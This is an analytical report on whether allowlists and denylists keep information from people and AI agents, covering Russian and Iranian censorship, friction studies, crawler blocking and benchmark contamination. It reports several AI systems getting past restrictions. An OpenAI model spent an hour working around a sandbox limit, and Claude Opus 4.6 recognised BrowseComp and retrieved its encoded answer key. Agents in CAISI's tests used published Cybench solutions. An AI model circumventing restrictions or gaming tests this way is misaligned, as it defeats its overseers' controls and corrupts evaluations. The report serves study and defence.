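An allowlist overblocks by design, and some sites on this one don't load either. In November 2025 a user of Habr, a Russian technology site, tested 26 domains on one operator's mobile network. Eleven worked, all of them Russian. The government's public services portal failed even though it was officially on the list, and Wikipedia failed in exactly the same way as Facebook, which Russia bans. The test took 13 minutes on a single phone, so it is weak evidence about other networks or later months. But Aris reports a similar failure in July 2026, when the website of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, wouldn't load on any of the four big operators'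 networks during restrictions.

The list also has a maximum size. It held more than 900 services by November 2026, according to Kommersant's *Шадаев заявил о близости предела для расширения «белого списка»* (2026), and the digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, said technical constraints on mobile operators left little room for more. Popularity isn't enough to decide which services get the remaining places. Govorit Moskva's *В Минцифры назвали количество включённых в белый список интернет-ресурсов* reports Shadayev's example of platforms that run charging stations for electric cars, which have few users but are essential to them.

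Shared hosting can make allowlists underblock too. If a permitted shop and a banned site use the same IP address, permitting the shop also opens the banned site. Meduza's *Russia's Digital Development Ministry tries to crack down on banned sites* (2026) describes a letter from the ministry asking hosting companies and content delivery networks to move permitted sites to separate ranges of addresses. Approved sites can also change. One source told the Russian outlet RBC that a company may register as an online store and later post a VPN, a service that carries a user's traffic through an encrypted tunnel to a server elsewhere. An allowlist therefore needs upkeep too, although its maintainers have to watch 900 services instead of the whole web.

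Iran has gone further and made access depend on who the user is. It cut off almost all international traffic on 8 January 2026, during mass protests. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) found that traffic stayed at about a quarter of its earlier level after connections returned late that month. NetBlocks, a group that monitors internet access, said Iran was now filtering the web by allowlist. NetBlocks didn't publish its evidence, but separate tests found WhatsApp completely blocked and many more websites failing than before. In a pilot at the Tehran Chamber of Commerce, applicants for international access had to prove their identity in person, register a fixed IP address and sign a pledge not to misuse the connection.

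The services Iran permitted for the general public included Google, Bing, ChatGPT and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. All four pass on text that first appeared elsewhere, so even this allowlist probably let through some material from blocked sites, though nobody seems to have measured how much.

The arrangement lasted about a month. Iran cut itself off again when the United States and Israel began military operations on 28 February. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) dates this shutdown from 1 March to 26 May. At its lowest point, only about 1% of the usual number of Iranian machines were visible from abroad. Iran has since restored international access to its previous level, according to Vesti.az's *Власти Ирана раскритиковали блокировки интернета*.

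### Were leaks the reason?

The Russian evidence mostly suggests that the government restricted mobile internet to defend against drones, not because denylists had let information leak through. Officials say that the shutdowns hinder Ukrainian drones, which use the phone network to navigate. In March 2026 the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that the outages were probably linked to "the primary need to ensure security", the Kyiv Independent reports. The sequence of events fits this account. Russia first cut off mobile internet altogether and then made exceptions, so the list of exceptions increased what people could reach during a shutdown. The head of the mobile operator VimpelCom has proposed full access for any subscriber whom an operator can confidently identify as a person and not a drone. That would make sense as a defence against drones but would do nothing to hide information.

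Chatham House's *Moscow internet blackouts* (2026) interprets the outages and the list as part of a campaign to cut off independent sources of information and prevent unrest. Both motives could be involved. The restrictions now extend beyond the emergencies that first justified them, and the ministry's letter about shared addresses was aimed at banned content, not drones.

Leaks had a clearer role in Iran. During its war with Israel in June 2025, the government said it was restricting the internet to deter cyberattacks. Aceto and colleagues describe measures that also disabled tools for getting around the filter. *Iran's Stealth Internet Blackout* (2025) reports tests in which ordinary web traffic and name lookups reached servers abroad but every other type of connection failed, including common kinds of VPN. Within the permitted web traffic, Iran still used a denylist, so google.com loaded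 but instagram.com didn't. The allowlist covered types of connection, and it closed a leak that a list of websites could never have closed. But that leak was the VPN, which gives its user the whole web at once. None of these accounts describes a government that tried to list the copies of forbidden pages and adopted an allowlist because it couldn't find them all.

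## Would a leaky filter slow an agent as it slows people?

A censor doesn't need to find every copy of a page if hardly anyone will look for one. This is the best case for a leaky denylist. Each entry makes a text slower or more expensive to reach, and many readers give up or never start. In *Censored*, a study of internet control in China, Roberts (2018) argues that a porous firewall serves the government better than a perfect one would. The few people who care enough can get through it, but they remain cut off from the wider public.

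### Censorship as a tax

Roberts divides censorship into fear, flooding and friction. Fear means threatening people with punishment, flooding means burying a subject under distracting material, and friction means leaving information available but making it harder to get. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Roberts (2017) compares friction to a tax that people pay in time or money. A VPN gets a reader past the Great Firewall, but the reader has to find one, install it and often pay for it.

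In a 2015 survey of urban residents in China, only 5% had ever got past the country's internet firewall. Of all respondents, 60% had used the internet, and 52% of those users knew that the firewall existed and that there were ways around it. Many who knew about the tools for bypassing it but didn't use them said that they had no reason to, didn't know how or found it too much bother, and very few mentioned fear.

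People may not admit in a survey that they evade censorship, but Roberts also has evidence from Twitter, which China blocks. Mainland China had about 100 times as many people online as Hong Kong, where Twitter was open, but about the same number of users regularly posted from each.

Friction deters people less when they notice it. In one of Roberts's experiments, some participants saw a simulated block page when they tried to read an article. They were more likely than the others to keep looking for material on the article's subject.

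A sudden block on something people use every day can also backfire. China blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. Roberts and William Hobbs measured the effect using a sample of posts tagged with a location in mainland China. The number of people posting to Instagram each day fell by almost half, from 6,368 to 3,376, but the rest found a way around the block. One VPN app rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth among iPhone downloads in China, and about six times as many people as usual joined Twitter. People who got a VPN only to keep using Instagram could now open everything else the firewall blocked.

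### When getting past the filter is free

If friction were the main reason people didn't read blocked news, removing it should make them read more. Chen and Yang (2019) tested this in *The Impact of Media Censorship* with about 1,800 students at two Beijing universities. They set aside the 331 who already used a circumvention tool and gave a random two-thirds of the others a free 18-month subscription to one. The tool took less than a minute to set up and then ran by default.

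Only 55% of the students who received the subscription without further encouragement activated it, whereas 86% of students who won a free account on Youku, a Chinese video service, activated theirs within a week. Among students who actively used the circumvention tool, fewer than 5% regularly read foreign news sites. Chen and Yang couldn't see what students read on encrypted sites such as Twitter, so they may have missed some political reading.

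Other students also received encouragement for four months. For the first two months, they received newsletters about blocked news sites, but their reading hardly changed. For the next two, Chen and Yang ran four quizzes and paid $2.50 for a correct answer in each. Students could find the answers within a couple of minutes, starting from the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition. Among those who had activated the tool, average reading time on that site rose to 5.6 minutes a week, and the increase lasted after the payments ended.

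Chen and Yang conclude that students had underestimated the value of foreign news until they read some. The newsletters' failure suggests that lack of awareness didn't explain why students avoided it, and the effect of such small payments suggests that fear wasn't the main reason either.

The experiment therefore supports the case for friction but also weakens it. Students had little interest in the blocked sites even when access was free, so a filter would have looked effective whether or not it worked. Many students did read a blocked site once they had a reason to.

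### Blocking one site or many

Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, studied three rounds of blocking in Britain. Courts ordered internet providers to block piracy sites, but the pirated films stayed online. A tracking company recorded which sites its paid volunteers visited for about three months before and after each round. Danaher and colleagues then checked whether heavy users of the blocked sites changed their habits more than light users did.

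| Start of blocking | Sites blocked | Visits to other piracy sites | Visits to VPN sites | Visits to paid streaming sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2012 | 1 (The Pirate Bay) | Rose | Rose | No lasting change |
| November 2013 | 19 | Fell for file-hosting sites, but not for torrent sites | Rose | Rose about 8% |
| November 2014 | 53 | Fell | No clear change | Rose 7% to 12% |

When only The Pirate Bay was unavailable, its users went elsewhere. The heaviest users' visits to other torrent sites, which index files for sharing through BitTorrent, rose from about 80 a month to 103. After the larger rounds of blocking, fewer people would already have known another site they trusted. Danaher and colleagues think the effort of finding and learning to use a new site pushed some of them to paid services.

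They also considered whether the larger rounds had made people more worried about enforcement. Such worry should also have reduced visits to torrent sites in 2013, but they found no fall there. Visits fell only at the file-hosting sites, which people had often reached through links on the blocked sites.

This is good evidence that an incomplete list can change people's behaviour if it covers enough of the popular routes. It's weaker evidence about how many sites a list needs, because other things changed between the rounds. Netflix, for example, had launched in Britain only four months before the first round. The film industry's trade association also helps fund the research group, although Danaher and colleagues say it had no control over the study. TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds* reports that a later study agrees with the earlier results, but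 nobody knows whether the effects last beyond a few months.

The blocking also had an easier goal than hiding a test answer from an agent. A film company gains whenever someone pays to watch a film instead of pirating it, even if other people still find the pirated copy.

### Which conditions carry over to an agent?

Low demand protects a leaky filter only when the agent has no use for the blocked information. An agent with a research question is much like a student with a paid quiz, because its instructions give it a reason to look for the answer even if the subject interests no one.

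Not knowing a way around a filter probably stops agents less often than it stops people. Almost half the internet users in the 2015 survey didn't know about the firewall or the ways around it. A model's training data probably included many descriptions of archives and mirrors, and its search tool may return a copy of a blocked page even if the model doesn't know where to find one.

A person may stop searching because it is tedious. There is no good reason to expect tedium to stop an agent, though the agent may run out of budget or lose track of its task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. A long search might therefore make an agent more likely to forget that a page is off limits while it keeps looking for the answer.

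Fear of punishment has no direct equivalent for an agent, since nobody can fine or imprison it. But a developer can train a model to respect limits, and an operator can inspect every action, which few governments could do for a whole population. This deterrent could be stronger than the one people face, but it comes from the training and monitoring, not the denylist.

People and agents differ most in how much effort each attempt takes. Someone who wants to get past the Great Firewall may have to choose and install a VPN. An agent may only have to run another search, which takes seconds and requires very little from its user.

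Suppose someone would spend at most ten minutes to learn a fact, and each attempt takes one minute and has a 2% chance of success. An attempt is worth 2% of ten minutes, or 12 seconds, so it isn't worth making. Now suppose someone else would pay $5 for the same fact and has an agent that can make an attempt for one cent. Each attempt is worth 2% of $5, or ten cents. If the chance of success stays at 2%, the 200th attempt is worth as much as the first, and all 200 cost $2.

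### The effect of repeated attempts

If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of finding an unlisted copy, the chance of finding at least one in n attempts is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. A person who tries five times would therefore find a copy about 10% of the time, while an agent that tries 200 times would find one about 98% of the time.

| Chance of success per attempt | 5 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
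|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 64% | 98% |
| 0.2% | 1% | 10% | 33% |
| 0.02% | 0.1% | 1% | 4% |

Improving the list still helps. Making each attempt a tenth as likely to succeed roughly cancels out a tenfold increase in attempts. If each attempt had a 0.02% chance of success, even an agent that tried 200 times would usually fail.

The 200 attempts can also be split among agents, such as forty that make five each and share their results. People share less of what they find. In Chen and Yang's experiment, a student whose roommate had learned of a censored event by reading foreign news was only 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly.

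Real attempts are unlikely to be independent. An agent may reword the same search many times and get the same results, or there may be no unlisted copy to find. Suppose half of the blocked facts have no unlisted copy, and each attempt to find one of the others succeeds 4% of the time. The average chance of success on the first attempt is still 2%, and the chance of at least one success in five attempts is still about 9%. But in 200 attempts the chance is only about 50%, because more searching can't find the half with no unlisted copy. A short test would barely distinguish this list from the one that fails 98% of the time over 200 attempts.

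The agent's chance of success on each attempt could also rise if earlier results help it choose better searches. An evaluator therefore can't safely estimate the effect of 200 attempts from a test that stops after five.

### How long do agents keep trying?

OpenAI's July 2026 report gives some evidence from an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. When earlier models reached a limit in their environment, they stopped and returned to the user. The newer model often kept trying. In one test, it spent an hour before it found a way past a restriction, on a part of the task that earlier models had given up on. At ten seconds per attempt, an hour would allow 360 attempts.

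OpenAI doesn't give the number of attempts or the share of runs in which the model persisted. The restriction was also part of a sandbox, not a denylist of websites (a later section covers the 2026 sandbox incidents). The report is good evidence that a developer can't assume a new model will stop where its predecessor did, but it doesn't show how long a typical search agent will look for a blocked fact.

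OpenAI also found it could reduce the problem. It paused access to the model, trained it to remember instructions better over long runs, and added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause the run. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It saw no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored limited access.

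A leaky denylist could be much more useful with an agent trained to stop at a refusal. If a blocked page returns an error, the agent can tell the user that the page is off limits and leave the subject alone. Roberts's block page made people more persistent, but for an agent trained this way, a clear notice might work better than a filter that silently removes results. The training doesn't help if the agent never encounters a refusal, for example because the answer appears in a search snippet. An agent might also interpret "this address is blocked" as permission to use another address, unless the operator explains that the restriction covers the information too.

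A cap on the number of searches is a simpler way to limit persistence. If each search has a 2% chance of finding the blocked fact, an agent limited to five searches finds it only about 10% of the time. But the cap also applies to legitimate research. An operator whose agent needs 50 searches to do its work has to allow 50, and an agent that used them all to look for the blocked fact would find it about 64% of the time.

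An agent usually won't try to get around the filter if the blocked fact is incidental to its task. An agent comparing prices for laboratory equipment has little reason to pursue one blocked page about a pathogen and can move on to the next result, much as most of the Beijing students ignored foreign news. A leaky list may do well in such cases, since it only has to prevent accidental contact. The evaluator's case is harder because the agent is looking for the blocked answer.

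Nobody appears to have published the experiment that would settle how much friction slows an agent. Researchers would give the same agents the same questions while varying the share of known copies on the denylist, the search budget, and whether the agent sees a refusal. They would record every attempt, including those in runs where the agent gave up, and check whether the final answer used the blocked fact. They would also need closed-book scores, which measure how well a model answers without outside sources, to separate what the agent found from what it already knew. A later section covers the leaks that researchers have measured in tests of search agents. Those results would be more useful for studying friction if they were broken down by the number of attempts.

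## Can a website keep its content out of AI search products by blocking them?

A website owner who blocks AI search products has much the same problem as an agent's operator, because refusing a connection doesn't remove the copies that search engines have already made. A product may read one of those copies without any intent to get around the block.

Website owners usually try to block crawlers, programs that collect web pages automatically, with a robots.txt file. Each rule in the file names a crawler, or covers all of them with an asterisk, and lists the parts of the site that are open or closed to it. The convention dates from 1994, and crawlers are free to ignore it. For *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, Cui, Zha and colleagues collected 582,281 of these files from popular websites and found that 42,930, or about 7%, named at least one crawler associated with AI products.

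A rule against one crawler doesn't affect the others. Common Crawl, for example, uses a crawler called CCBot and publishes a huge collection of web text that many AI developers use for training. Cui and colleagues found 5,880 cases in which a site's rules for CCBot conflicted with its rules for an AI company's own crawler. If a site blocks the company's crawler but allows CCBot, its text may still end up in the company's training data.

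### Different facts for each visitor

In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) worked out which crawlers' copies of web pages chatbots were using. They set up 20 websites about invented people and companies, each with ten blanks in its text. When a crawler arrived, the site filled the blanks with random details, called canary tokens, and showed that crawler the same details on every later visit. One crawler might read that Alice was from New York, and another that she was from Los Angeles. If a chatbot later said she was from Los Angeles, it had probably used the second crawler's copy.

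The researchers submitted the sites to Google, Bing and Brave, waited two months, and then asked 22 chatbots about them in March and April 2026. In the first prompt, they told the chatbot to search the internet and asked about each planted detail. In the second, they asked whether it had found any other versions of the site. Four chatbots, including DeepSeek, never returned anything from the sites, which left 18.

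A chatbot could also guess a planted detail. To guard against this, Seiden and colleagues ignored numbers, which chatbots produce for many other reasons, and any crawler linked to a chatbot by only one detail.

Ten of the 18 chatbots returned details that the sites had shown to the crawlers of Google, Bing or Brave. Some of the ten, such as Google's Gemini, belong to companies with their own search engines, but others used another company's. Claude returned details shown to Brave's crawler, and its use of Brave was already public. Perplexity, an AI search company, and Alibaba's Qwen returned details shown to Google's crawler, but their use of Google was not already public.

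A crawler can give a false name, so the researchers checked where these visits came from. Every visit behind the Google matches came from Google's own network, so the researchers concluded that the chatbots were reading search results, not sending crawlers disguised as Google's.

All the details that the researchers traced in Claude's answers had gone to Brave's crawler. Blocking only Anthropic's crawlers would probably not have kept those details out of the answers. The site's owner would also have had to leave Brave's search index, and leaving Google's index would mean losing a large source of readers.

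### What happened when the sites closed

Seiden and colleagues then took ten of the sites offline and gave the other ten a robots.txt file that disallowed every crawler. They repeated their questions one week and two weeks later.

| Result during the two weeks | Chatbots |
|---|---|
| Returned details from both groups of sites | ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, ERNIE, Gemini, Grok, Kimi, Perplexity, Qwen, Reka, Venice, Vibe |
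| Returned details from the robots.txt sites only | Granite, Llama, Nova |
| Stopped for both groups | Duck.ai |
| Unclear | Solar, Step-3 |

The result for Solar is unclear because the paper's summary and weekly results conflict on whether it returned anything from the closed sites. Step-3 returned nothing from them, but it had rarely returned anything before.

The offline sites give the clearest evidence. Nobody could fetch a page from them, so the 12 chatbots in the first row must have used copies made earlier.

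The robots.txt result has two possible explanations. A chatbot might have used an old copy of the page, or its crawler might have ignored the file and fetched the page again. Seiden and colleagues don't accuse any company of ignoring the file. Using an old copy wouldn't break the file's rules, which cover fetching pages but not using pages already fetched. Granite, Llama and Nova could have been reading the barred sites live or using stored copies that they discard when a site disappears.

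Duck.ai, from the search company DuckDuckGo, stopped returning details from both groups of sites within a week and started again within a week of the sites reopening. The researchers think it probably checks whether a site is available and what its robots.txt file permits. An AI product can evidently stop returning a site's content after the site withdraws access, but most of these products didn't.

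Perplexity returned details from the barred sites after one week. After two weeks it no longer did, though it still returned details from the offline sites. It may have been slow to act on the new rules, but with so few sites, the change could also be due to chance.

The study covered only 20 websites, and all the questions came from one American university's network. The prompts also pushed the chatbots to find whatever they could, so an ordinary question might bring up less. Two weeks is a short time for a search engine to drop a page, so a longer test might have found fewer copies.

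Most importantly, search engines had indexed every site in the study before it blocked crawlers. The results are good evidence that an owner can't quickly withdraw a page by blocking crawlers, but they don't show how well blocking protects a page that no crawler has copied.

### Sites that refused from the start

In August 2025, Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, tested whether blocking Perplexity's crawlers would keep a site's content out of its answers. Corral, Singhal and colleagues describe the test in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*. Cloudflare registered new domains that no search engine had indexed, barred all crawlers in robots.txt, and blocked Perplexity's two declared crawlers at the network. When its staff asked Perplexity about the domains, the answers still described their contents in detail.

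Cloudflare said Perplexity had switched to a crawler that was disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser and changed its IP address. Cloudflare estimated that this crawler made 3 to 6 million requests a day across all the sites it could observe.

Perplexity rejected the analysis and suggested that Cloudflare "needed a clever publicity moment" (Daring Fireball, 2025). According to TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools*, it said that Cloudflare had confused its traffic with that of BrowserBase, a company that runs web browsers for many customers. Perplexity said it made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through BrowserBase. It also said that it fetched pages to answer users' questions, which it considers different from crawling.

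Cloudflare has a commercial interest, because it sells tools for blocking crawlers and promotes them in the same post. If Perplexity is right about BrowserBase, the figure of 3 to 6 million is far too high. But that wouldn't explain why Perplexity's answers included text from unindexed sites that had blocked its declared crawlers. The accusation about the test sites is therefore stronger than the estimate of how often such crawling happens.

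In the test, blocking worked when Cloudflare stopped the disguised crawler too. Perplexity then answered from other websites, and its answers no longer included specific details from the blocked sites. Those sites were new and unindexed, so there was probably no copy for Perplexity to find elsewhere.

ChatGPT stopped crawling when Cloudflare's robots.txt file barred it, and also when the file allowed it but the site returned a block page. But on their own server, Cui and colleagues found that the same OpenAI crawler fetched addresses that their robots.txt file disallowed. Neither account explains the difference. Robots.txt works only while each company's crawler obeys it, whereas a server-enforced block at least forces a crawler to disguise itself.

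### A post that only Google could read

In May 2024, Reddit told Perplexity to stop using its content without a licence, however Perplexity obtained it. According to Reddit's *Complaint* (2025), filed in New York in October 2025, Perplexity replied that it would respect Reddit's robots.txt file. Reddit alleges that Perplexity's citations of Reddit then increased fortyfold.

Reddit says it tested how its text was getting through by creating a post that only Google's crawler could reach. Within hours, Perplexity's answers included the post's contents. Reddit alleges that Perplexity got the text from companies that collect Google's results pages in bulk and sell the data. Citing figures it subpoenaed from Google, Reddit says three such companies collected about three billion results pages containing Reddit material in two weeks of July 2025.

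These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, and no court has decided whether they are true. SerpApi, one of the three companies, says it strongly disagrees with them. Perplexity has raised a free-speech defence, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI lawsuits. In July 2026 a judge ruled that most of the case could proceed, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*.

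In the canary-token study, Perplexity also returned details that the sites had shown only to Google's crawler, which supports one part of Reddit's account. The study doesn't show who collected those details or whether anyone broke the law.

If Reddit is right about how Perplexity got its posts, Perplexity could have used them and still kept its promise about robots.txt, because its crawler wouldn't have needed to visit Reddit. That is why Reddit's demand covered the content "regardless of the means" by which Perplexity got it, but no rule about crawler visits can enforce that demand.

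### Archives as a way in

Some publishers now worry about the Internet Archive for the same reason. Robert Hahn, who handles licensing at *The Guardian*, said that the archive's API would have been "an obvious place" for AI companies to extract articles, according to Engadget's *Publishers are blocking the Internet Archive*. *The New York Times* has also blocked the archive.

Local newspaper chains, including McClatchy, Advance Local and Tribune Publishing, then began restricting the Internet Archive's crawlers too (Deck and Tameez, 2026, *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access*). No publisher had confirmed to Deck and Tameez that an AI company had taken its articles through the archive. Mark Graham, who directs the archive's Wayback Machine, calls the concern understandable but unfounded (Techdirt, 2026, *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing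 It Is*). Graham says the archive has controls against large-scale extraction (Fortune, 2026).

The archive could supply blocked articles to AI products, as it did to readers in Pakistan, but there is much less evidence for this route than for search indexes, and it isn't clear that AI products use the archive much. Blocking the archive's crawler also has a downside, because the archive keeps an independent record of stories that a publisher later edits or deletes. The block doesn't affect copies held by search engines.

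### Browsers that rebuild the article

Blocking AI crawlers may not stop AI browsers, which can open and read pages on a user's behalf. Columbia Journalism Review's *How AI Browsers Sneak Past Blockers and Paywalls* (2025) describes reporters asking for the full text of a 9,000-word, subscriber-only article in *MIT Technology Review*. ChatGPT and Perplexity's ordinary chatbot said they couldn't open it because the magazine blocked their crawlers, but the two companies' browsers, Atlas and Comet, returned the article.

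To a website, Atlas looks like a person using Chrome, so rules against OpenAI's crawlers don't apply to it. The magazine's paywall didn't stop Atlas from reading the article, because the site sent the full text to the browser and then covered it with a request to subscribe. Other publishers, such as *The Wall Street Journal*, don't send the full text until the reader has logged in.

This result may not have lasted. The Indian technology site Gadgets 360 made the same request after the article appeared, and the browsers refused, according to MediaPost's *Pushing Past The Paywall*.

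In the reporters' other tests, Atlas acted more like an agent with a denylist, because it seemed to avoid pages from publishers that were suing OpenAI. When asked to summarize an article from one of them, *PCMag*, it drew on posts about the article, syndicated copies, quotations on other sites and related coverage. When asked about an article in *The New York Times*, it summarized reports on the same subject from *The Guardian*, *The Washington Post*, Reuters and the Associated Press.

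Atlas avoided both publishers' pages, as a denylist would require, and still gave the user much of what they asked for. The user missed anything that only the *Times* had reported, and the *Times* lost the visit. If an operator had blocked the *Times* to hide a fact that all five outlets published, the block would have failed. These were a few informal tests, and the reporters don't say how closely the summaries matched the originals.

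### The index behind an agent's search tool

A search index stores copies of web pages, and in the canary-token study those copies remained for at least two weeks after the websites were gone. If an operator blocks a site everywhere except in the agent's search tool, the agent can still reach those copies.

Unlike the website owner, the operator can use a denylist inside the search tool to drop the site's own results, such as a copy made by Brave's crawler. Syndicated versions of the page and news reports about it would still get through.

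An operator could use a canary token, which is an invented detail, to check whether the index's copies of a blocked site still reach the agent. The operator would publish the detail on a website it controls, wait for search engines to index it, add the site to the denylist and ask the agent about the detail. A correct answer would mean that a copy is getting through. A wrong answer would be less informative, because the agent might still find the real fact that the operator wants to hide. Other websites may already have repeated that fact, whereas nobody else has a reason to repeat an invented detail.

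## Do denylists keep test answers from search agents?

Tests of search agents give the cleanest measurements of how well a denylist works, because the evaluator knows exactly which information the agent isn't supposed to find. Most of these tests use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key, so that developers can compare models. Many answer keys are on the public web. Researchers call it search-time contamination when a search agent finds a test's questions or answers there during the test.

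In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) introduced the term and measured how often such contamination happens. They tested three of Perplexity's search agents on three benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 expert-level questions), SimpleQA (questions with short factual answers) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). They recorded every source the agents retrieved and checked those sources for copies of the benchmarks on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets and models.

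The agents retrieved a copy for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 1% in SimpleQA and 2% to 4% in GPQA. Hugging Face already restricted access to the official copies of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA, but other users had uploaded unrestricted copies. Search agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic almost never retrieved anything from Hugging Face, perhaps because their tools couldn't read its dataset pages.

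### Blocking the main source

On Humanity's Last Exam, Perplexity's most thorough agent scored about 20 percentage points higher on the contaminated questions than on the rest. Those questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%.

The 15% figure comes from the August 2025 version of *Search-Time Data Contamination*. The later workshop version reports a drop without giving its size, and instead highlights the difference of up to 20% on Humanity's Last Exam. The 15% figure better measures the denylist's effect because it compares the same questions with and without the site, but its absence from the later version is a reason to treat it as approximate.

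The effect on a whole benchmark is much smaller. If accuracy falls by 15 points on 3.4% of the questions, the total score falls by about half a point. Han and colleagues point out that even one point can change the ranking of the top models on Humanity's Last Exam.

Han and colleagues also looked for signs of leaks elsewhere by running the full benchmarks with different parts of the web blocked. Blocking Hugging Face lowered scores a little on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA, while turning off search lowered them far more. They suggest that papers, blogs and mirrors could also be supplying answers. But search is supposed to help an agent, so most of the benefit that remained after blocking Hugging Face could come from legitimate research.

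Limiting the agents to pages from before each benchmark's release produced a more suggestive result. Scores on the same two benchmarks fell, although the questions shouldn't require anything newer. The later pages may have included copies of the questions, or just better explanations of the subjects.

### Leaks on other sites

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues examined a wider range of sites. They mainly tested Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research, an agent that shows every search it makes, on six benchmarks of medical and scientific questions. They listed suspicious URL patterns, which covered Hugging Face, GitHub, flashcard and homework sites, the benchmarks' names, and general words such as "quiz" and "test". A language model then checked whether the retrieved text contained both the exact question and its answer.

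| Benchmark | Questions that brought up a suspicious address | Questions where the agent retrieved the answer key |
|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 74% | 24% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (149 questions) | 48% | 2% |
| MedXpertQA | 41% | 1% |
| MedQA | 32% | 3% |
| Medbullets | 32% | 3% |
| MMLU (medical questions) | 30% | 8% |

Used as a denylist, these patterns would block a lot of harmless material. On MedXpertQA, suspicious addresses came up for about 40 times as many questions as leaked answers did. The patterns could also miss leaks on kinds of sites that Wang and colleagues hadn't anticipated.

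Suspicious addresses didn't reliably help the agent, since accuracy on questions that brought one up was higher on four benchmarks and lower on two. Retrieving a leaked answer did help. On MedMCQA, the agent's accuracy rose from 19% to 79% in the step after that, though the 19% counts as wrong any step where the agent hadn't yet proposed an answer.

Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination can inflate scores on Humanity's Last Exam by up to 4%. That matches the gap between the agent's overall score, 24.8%, and its score on questions with no suspicious address, 20.8%. But the agent retrieved a leaked answer for only three of the 149 questions, which could have added two points at most. The rest of the gap may come from a difference in difficulty or from leaks that the check missed.

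A high leak rate can also have little effect on a score. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without it.

Valyu, an agent that draws on selected professional sources, had no such leaks on the same 100 questions. Wang and colleagues then tried it on PubMedQA, whose questions come from abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical papers that Valyu searches. The leak rate was 78% according to the main text and 65% according to the appendix. Valyu's selection of sources excluded exam websites but couldn't prevent leaks on a test built from those sources.

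### What an evaluator's list looks like

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes the denylist the company used for Humanity's Last Exam. The search and fetch tools block any address that contains one of the list's 27 patterns. Some patterns cover whole websites, including Hugging Face and several homework sites, while others cover a single X post, discussion thread or news article. The benchmark's paper needs three patterns because one repository serves it at three addresses.

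Somebody evidently had to find those individual pages first. Besides using the list, Anthropic had another model read every transcript and look for answers taken from pages about the benchmark. Staff checked the cases it flagged and marked the confirmed ones wrong. Eleven days after the first update to the card, a better version of this check found three more cases, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

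### A second copy of the answer file

The best-known case involves BrowseComp, OpenAI's benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are on the web but hard to find. Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 on it in early 2026, using a lead agent that gave research tasks to other agents that had search, fetching and code tools.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* reports that after hundreds of failed searches on one question, the model inferred that the question might come from a test. It went through known benchmarks until it identified BrowseComp, then looked for the answer file, which was public in an encoded form. The first copy was in a format that its web tool couldn't process, so it found another on Hugging Face.

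The model got answers this way on two questions. It tried and failed on 16 others because of problems such as file formats and login requirements. In four cases, it gave up its original search and never produced a usable answer.

Anthropic hadn't told the model to avoid any part of the web, so it broke no rule. The episode is still relevant to denylists because the unreadable file had the same effect as a denylist entry for one address. The agent had already identified what to look for, so when it couldn't read the first copy, it looked for a second.

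The unintended solutions had little effect on the scores. Anthropic's improved check flagged 11 of them in the multi-agent run. The company updated its denylist and ran those questions again, and 8 of the 11 answers were still correct. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic also flagged 11 solutions. Five were still correct on the second run, and the score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

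The choice of remedy mattered more than this. If Anthropic had marked all 11 of Opus's answers wrong, as it did with three flagged answers in a single-agent run, the score would have been about 85.9%.

The agent may have found the eight answers through legitimate research, which is what BrowseComp is meant to measure, or it may have used an unnoticed leak or recalled the answers from training (covered in a later section). An evaluator can be fairly content with this result, since the denylist only had to hide the answer key. But the same list would have failed on 8 of the 11 questions for an operator who wanted to hide the facts themselves.

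### Answers that arrive through code

In late 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, searched its old test logs for similar behaviour. One of its benchmarks, Cybench, has 40 tasks from hacking competitions. In each task, the agent has to break into a system or examine files to find a secret string called a flag. Former competitors have published solutions to many of the tasks. CAISI found three cases of GPT-5 solving a task with an online solution and one of o3, an older OpenAI model, doing so. It found none for the other models.

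On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix old bugs in real software, o3 twice looked up a newer version of the software that already included the fix. CAISI had left internet access on because the agents needed to install other programs.

Successful lookups were rare, but the agents made them with a shell and Python, not a search tool, so a denylist inside the search tool would not have affected them. CAISI also found that agents had read one Cybench flag in a configuration file that its staff had accidentally left in the test environment, where no web filter could have blocked access to it.

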